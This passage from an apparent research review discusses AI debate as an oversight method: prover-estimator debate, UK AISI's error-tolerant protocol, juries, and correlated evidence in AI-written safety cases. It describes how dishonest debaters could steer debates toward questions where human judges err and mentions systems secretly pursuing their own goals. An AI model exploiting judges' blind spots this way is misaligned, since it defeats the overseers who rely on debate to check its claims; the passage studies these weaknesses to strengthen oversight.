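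The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a version of the method in which one system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. This is meant to remove the advantage of obfuscated arguments, since the estimator can express doubt without finding a flaw. A human judges only small claims, at the end. The judge's task is easier in one respect, because she never has to assess the whole argument. But she also can't notice if the prover uses the same word in two different senses in separate claims, a weakness that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

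Prover-estimator debate also assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. A judge who compromises could therefore do more damage here than in an ordinary debate. Suppose an answer depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, so that the probability of all five being true is 77%. If the estimator has learned from a judge who compromises, and so gives each claim only 85%, that probability falls to 44%. The answer then looks more likely to be false than true, even though the estimator still rates each claim as probably true. The protocol should return no answer when a question is unstable, so compromise might make it useless on long arguments without making it unsafe.

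### Tolerating errors on a few questions

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. UK AISI has worked out a version of this idea for cases where nobody knows which questions judges get wrong. The proposal replaces the assumption that judges are always right with the weaker assumption that they are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions.

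The debate has a proponent, which tries to establish a claim, and an opponent, which tries to refute it. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a distribution of questions, μ, and assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from it.
2. The opponent chooses a rule, *R*, that gives each question *x* the value 1 if the opponent rejects the judge's answer to it, and 0 otherwise.
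3. The opponent can't reject too many. For questions drawn from μ, the rule must satisfy

   Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε

4. The two sides debate the claim. When the debate reaches a question for the judge, her answer stands if *R* is 0. If *R* is 1, the opponent can replace her answer with any answer it likes.

The opponent may reject any small enough set of questions, including the set the judges actually get wrong. A claim that survives the opponent's best choice would therefore also survive the judges' mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent wins if and only if it has an argument that holds up under any errors on a fraction ε of the questions. UK AISI is less sure what happens with realistic debaters, which can use only rules simple enough to compute.

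Suppose judges normally receive 10,000 questions, of which 50 depend on their false belief about old bridges, and ε is 1%. The opponent can reject 100 answers, so it can reject all 50 of these. To show that the crane may cross, the proponent needs an argument that doesn't depend on any of the rejected answers. It might use a load test that judges can assess without knowing the bridge's age.

The rule makes claims harder to establish, which is useful when the main danger is accepting a false claim, but it can also prevent the proponent from establishing a true one. A second debate on the opposite claim may fail for the same reason, leaving the official unsure whether to let the crane cross.

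A comment on the proposal illustrates this point with a judge who can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever, a problem that no general procedure can solve. The judge's answers about one program, and about everything relevant to it, are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. The opponent could therefore reject all the relevant answers, and the proponent would have to prove its claim without the judge's help. The rule seems to give the opponent too much power whenever only a few questions bear on the claim.

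The comment assumes that the opponent chooses its rule after learning which claim is under debate. The practical version seems to allow this. A rule covering every possible question would be too long to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of the opponent, made after the debate's question is known. When the debate reaches a question for the judge, the developer asks the copy whether to reject her answer, then resets the copy so that it can't adjust its replies to the course of the debate. The developer also tests the copy on questions drawn from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many answers. The copy has to decide in advance how it would treat questions that may come up much later, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how to make that manageable.

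### Debaters can choose where the judge is wrong

The formula depends on μ, which could most obviously be either the distribution of questions that people normally answer or the distribution that trained debaters produce. UK AISI points out that these could be very different, because debaters could steer the debate towards unusual questions. Judges might be wrong on most of those questions even if they are rarely wrong on normal ones.

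A small error rate can become a large one even if debaters have only a few choices. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of being wrong on each question, independently of the others, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 20 questions. There is a 64% chance that the judge is wrong on at least one. An honest opponent should steer away from such questions, so the risk depends on which side has more control over where the debate ends.

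The mathematics experiment illustrates the difference between the two distributions, because the same judge did worse after training changed what the model showed it. Debate slowed this decline, which suggests that a critic can make the questions less likely to lead the judge into mistakes.

Developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, so they can measure ε on that distribution instead. This figure is more relevant, but it may not be small. If 40% of the questions that reach the judge concern old bridges, and she is wrong about all of them, ε must be at least 40%. An opponent that could replace 40% of the answers would be very hard to beat, even when it was wrong.

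Another reader asked how anyone could determine ε, since debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply is to check a sample of questions more thoroughly, for example by giving a team of experts more time. If the team rechecked 300 randomly chosen answers and overturned none, a developer could be 95% confident that the judges disagreed with the team on fewer than about 1% of such questions. But the test wouldn't detect mistakes that the team shares with the judges, and the sample would have to come from μ, which may be hard to identify.

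A second reply is that the developer could increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it slightly. This admittedly isn't ideal. It gives as much protection as possible while still allowing useful progress, but it doesn't guarantee that the judges' real error rate is below ε.

### What juries could add

Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 paper, in which Konstantinos Voudouris and coauthors urgently call for solutions to judge hacking. Voudouris's team shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

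In the terms of UK AISI's proposal, a jury helps if it reduces ε. If three judges each have false beliefs that make them wrong on 10% of questions, and those beliefs are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. To get this benefit, a developer needs judges who are wrong about different questions.

The experiments described in the previous section give limited support to using juries, since voting helped panels of people but not panels of AI models with assigned stances. The debaters in those experiments also had not been trained against a jury. Such training could still teach debaters to exploit errors that most of the jurors share, so researchers would have to measure the jury's error rate again afterwards.

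The other option is to improve individual judgment. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with limited attention and a lack of expertise. They argue that AI developers depend on human judgment at every stage of training, but that researchers have rarely examined how reliable it is.

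### Correct judgments that don't add up

Even judges who make no systematic errors on individual questions might not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI systems do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. Three of the four authors also worked on the safety case, so they are partly criticizing their own approach.

The final question in such a plan is how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. The answer will probably depend on many studies. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and sees ten studies, each of which counts as 2-to-1 evidence that the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the system is safe become 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. If they all depend on one assumption, so that they are either all sound or all misleading, they are worth no more than one study. The odds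 are only 2 to 1, and the risk is 33%.

A judge could assess every study correctly and still be wrong by this much. Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AI systems to make the problem worse, because those systems share training data and often the same underlying model. Human reviewers may also share biases. If reviewers asked an AI system to pick out a few key studies, they would have less evidence to combine, but they would have to trust its choice.

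Debate can break a mathematical proof into steps, and if every step is correct, so is the proof. A safety assessment is harder to divide because each part yields a probability and the parts depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine these probabilities.

They add that the parts of a question may also be hard to judge. For example, experts could reasonably disagree about how far an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model applies to a much more capable one. Breaking up the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has shown how often that is true of safety research.

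An opposing debater might help by pointing out that the ten studies share an assumption. The judge should then be less confident in their conclusion, but she would have to decide how much less. Some connections are harder to point out, because a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.
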